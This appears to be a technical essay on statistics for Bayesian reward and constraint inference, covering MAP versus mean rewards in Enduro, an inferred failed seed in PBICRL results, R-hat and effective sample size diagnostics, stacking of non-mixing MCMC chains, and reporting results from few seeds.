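Counting how often each feature is selected on its own can mislead when features overlap. Suppose entering a hazard always sets off an alarm. Five of ten runs might treat only the hazard as a constraint, and the other five only the alarm. A rule that keeps features selected in more than half the runs would then discard both, although every run found a constraint. Reporting how often each combination of features is selected avoids this mistake.

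### MAP and mean rewards in Enduro

The choice of how to summarize a chain can greatly affect an agent's score. In Brown and colleagues' results for the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on the posterior mean reward scored 487.7, while the agent trained on the MAP reward scored 135.0. In Breakout, they scored 390.7 and 393.1, respectively.

The paper is inconsistent about which Enduro score belongs to which reward, since a table and a sentence in its appendix reverse the labels used in the main results. The labels in the main results are probably correct. An agent trained on the average of the sampled rewards should score higher under that average than one trained on the MAP reward. In a separate evaluation, the policy labelled "mean" had a predicted value of 1,206.9 under the average, compared with 395.2 for the policy labelled "MAP".

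The shortage of data may explain the gap. The reward has 64 weights, but the ranking contains only 12 demonstrations. Among weight vectors of the fixed length, the posterior depends only on the total rewards of those demonstrations, which are at most 12 different combinations of the weights. In the other 52 or more dimensions, many different weights are equally probable. The MAP estimate includes whatever values the chain happened to have in those dimensions, while averaging cancels most of them out.

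The choice between the mean and MAP rewards doesn't always matter in practice. With features trained on the ranking alone, the two Enduro scores were 472.7 and 479.3. Bad luck in training could also have contributed to the larger gap. The reported standard deviations, 89.4 for the mean reward and 24.8 for the MAP reward, measure variation across 30 episodes of play, not across repeated training runs. Training several agents on each reward would show whether the gap persists.

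### One bad run out of five

Papadimitriou and Brown also tested how PBICRL's error depends on the number of demonstrations. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over five seeds, of the squared error in the boundary's location.

| Demonstrations per group | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.68 ± 98.68 | 0.78 ± 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 0.41 ± 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.073 ± 0.12 | 0.20 ± 0.29 |
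| 200 | 0.017 ± 0.017 | 0.011 ± 0.009 |

In both tasks, the average error fell with each increase in the number of demonstrations. Some of these decreases are uncertain, such as the one from 50 to 100 demonstrations for Ant, where the standard deviations are at least as large as the means.

One of the five runs behind the first HalfCheetah entry almost certainly failed. The paper doesn't list the five errors, so this is an inference from their mean and standard deviation. Because squared errors can't be negative, five errors with a mean of 50.68 can have a standard deviation of at most 101.4, which occurs when four are zero and the fifth is about 253. The reported standard deviation, 98.68, is close to that maximum. One error of about 248 and four of about 1.3 would reproduce both reported figures. If the researchers used the other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides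 by four instead of five, the largest error would be nearer 227.

The failed run missed the boundary by a distance of 15 or 16, while the others were typically off by one or two. The mean squared error of 50.68 corresponds to a distance of about 7, which does not match the error of any run.

The sampler may have got stuck. If the proposed boundary lies behind the starting line, every step in every trajectory counts as a violation, so the penalty cancels out of the comparisons. If it lies beyond the furthest point any robot reached, no step counts as a violation. In both cases, small shifts of the boundary leave the likelihood unchanged, so the likelihood does not guide the chain. An error of 15 or 16 would put the boundary well behind the start or far past its true position at 8.

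The 20 trajectories in each group may instead have been uninformative. Running several chains on the trajectories from the failed run would help distinguish the two causes. If the other chains find the boundary, the sampler caused the failure. If they all fail in the same way, the cause is more likely the data.

### Checking whether chains agree

The standard check for agreement between chains is a number called R-hat. It compares the spread of all the samples together with the spread inside each chain. The usual version first cuts each chain in half, so that it can also detect a chain that is still drifting:

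R-hat = √[((N − 1)/N × W + V) / W]

N is the number of samples in each half-chain, W is the average variance within the half-chains, and V is the variance of their means. If the chains agree, V is tiny and R-hat is close to 1.

For the five runs above, suppose the effective penalty varies around −10 with a standard deviation of 1 in three chains and stays at 0 in the other two. Then W is 0.6, V is about 26.7 and R-hat is about 6.7. If an indicator never flips within any chain, W is zero and R-hat is undefined, so an analyst has to compare the indicator's values directly across chains. R-hat should be computed from the effective penalties, because a switched-off penalty weight may vary differently in each chain, which would make R-hat misleadingly high.

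The traditional R-hat can miss differences in spread between chains, and it can also fail when some samples are extremely large. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, simulated four chains, one with only a third of the variance of the others. The traditional R-hat stayed well below 1.1, a widely used threshold, in all 1,000 repetitions. Their version replaces each sample with its rank, which limits the effect of extreme values, and also checks distances from the median, which reveals differences in spread.

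*Rank-Normalization, Folding, and Localization: An Improved R-hat for Assessing Convergence of MCMC* recommends running at least four chains from varied starting points and using the results only if R-hat is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is above 400. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average as precisely as the chains do. At 400, the computational error in the posterior mean is 5 per cent of the posterior standard deviation.

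The effective sample size for Bayesian REX is probably far smaller than the number of steps. In every game except Seaquest, each step added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.005 to each of the 64 weights. By a rough calculation, the whole chain is worth around 100 independent draws in directions that the ranking doesn't constrain, even if every proposal was accepted. That is enough for a reasonable estimate of the mean, but a 5th percentile, which Brown and colleagues use as a lower bound on a policy's value, would rest on about five independent draws in the tail. Vehtari and colleagues provide a separate effective sample size for the tails for this reason.

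A single chain can also give an estimate of effective sample size that is far too high. If the posterior has several separate peaks and the chain stays near one of them, its samples may look almost independent. When several chains reach different peaks, the combined effective sample size is close to the number of peaks found, which would be about two for the five runs above. At the reported speed of five minutes per 100,000 samples, four chains of the original length would take only about 40 minutes on the same laptop.

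### Stacking chains that disagree

Running the chains for longer may not fix a high R-hat, because well-separated peaks can keep the chains apart for any practical length of time. Averaging the chains equally then gives each peak a weight that depends on how many chains happened to start near it. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (Yao, Vehtari and Gelman, 2020) gives an example in which four of eight chains settle on a wrong peak, so an equal average gives that peak half the weight.

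Their alternative, stacking, weights each chain by how well it helps to predict answers it hasn't used:

1. Run many chains from widely spread starting points and check that each has settled down. Chains that found the same region can form a group.
2. For each chain and each answer, estimate the probability that the chain would have given to that answer without having seen it. The method does this by reweighting the existing samples, so there is no need to run the chain again.
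3. Find the chain weights, positive or zero and adding up to 1, that make the combined predictions as accurate as possible.
4. Add more chains until the accuracy stops improving.

The third step maximises the sum over all answers of

log(v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + …)

where vₖ is the weight of chain k and pₖ is the probability it gives to the answer in question. Suppose one chain treats hazards as a constraint. It gives seven answers a probability of 0.9 and three answers a probability of 0.3. Another chain ignores hazards and gives all ten answers a probability of 0.6. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The first chain is better overall, but the second compensates for its three bad predictions.

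These weights are not posterior probabilities, so a stacking weight of 0.8 doesn't mean there is an 80 per cent chance that hazards are a constraint. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman give another example, in which half the data lie around 10 and half around −10, but the model allows only one centre. The exact posterior puts almost all its probability on one of the two centres, while stacking gives them weights of 0.52 and 0.48. They argue that prediction is the more relevant goal when a posterior has several peaks, because this often means that no single set of parameters describes the data.

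In preference data, the peaks might represent two people with different priorities. Stacking would predict their pooled answers better than either peak alone. But a robot that serves one of them still needs that person's weights, and averaging the peaks could produce weights that suit neither person.

Stacking also needs care when the comparisons come from ranked groups. If an analyst leaves out one of PBICRL's 10,800 pairs, both of its trajectories still appear in many other pairs, and those pairs largely determine the missing answer. A fairer test would leave out every pair that involves a particular trajectory.

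### Reporting results from a few seeds

Guidance on small numbers of runs comes mostly from reinforcement learning, where each run trains an agent. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that 3 to 10 runs per task were common, and they recommend reporting an interval instead of a single average. They calculate the interval by bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies across those samples. They resample separately within each task before combining the results.

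This worked well with 10 runs on each of 26 Atari games, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that it is less useful for a single task with few runs, because a handful of results may not represent the full range well. With the HalfCheetah errors inferred above, a 95 per cent bootstrap interval for the mean would run from about 1 to 149. A standard interval based on the t-distribution, which assumes roughly normal results, would run from about −86 to 188, even though a squared error can't be negative.

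More runs are the only reliable way to find rare failures. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that performed very badly in about 5 per cent of training runs. The chance of seeing no such failure is about 60 per cent with ten runs and 77 per cent with five. When none appears, the agent looks better and more consistent than it is.

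Trimming extreme results has a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results, because it is more stable across many tasks. On the HalfCheetah errors, it would remove most or all of the influence of the failed run. Patterson and colleagues caution against discarding such outliers, since occasional failure may be an important property of the algorithm. For example, a user would want to know if the algorithm sometimes misplaced a safety boundary.

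Confidence intervals and standard errors describe uncertainty about the average, so they shrink as runs accumulate, even if one run in five fails. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend also reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They trained agents 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On one task, 30 per cent of the runs failed, but all the failures fell outside one standard deviation of the mean.

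Five runs are too few to estimate a 5th percentile, so it is better to list all five results. Patterson and colleagues describe tolerance intervals, which widen a percentile range to allow for the small number of runs. An analyst needs 46 runs to be 95 per cent confident that the lowest and highest results enclose 90 per cent of all possible runs. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, examined comparisons of algorithms across several environments. It found that bootstrap intervals often missed the true value when there were few seeds, and that researchers needed at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment to trust them.

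Training an agent in every run often takes too much compute to allow that many runs, but inferring a few weights from comparisons takes much less. A researcher could run dozens of chains on each of several data sets, then train a few agents on each of a small number of the learned rewards. Comparing agents trained on the same reward shows how much results vary because of randomness in training, and comparing the averages for different rewards shows how much of the variation comes from the inference.
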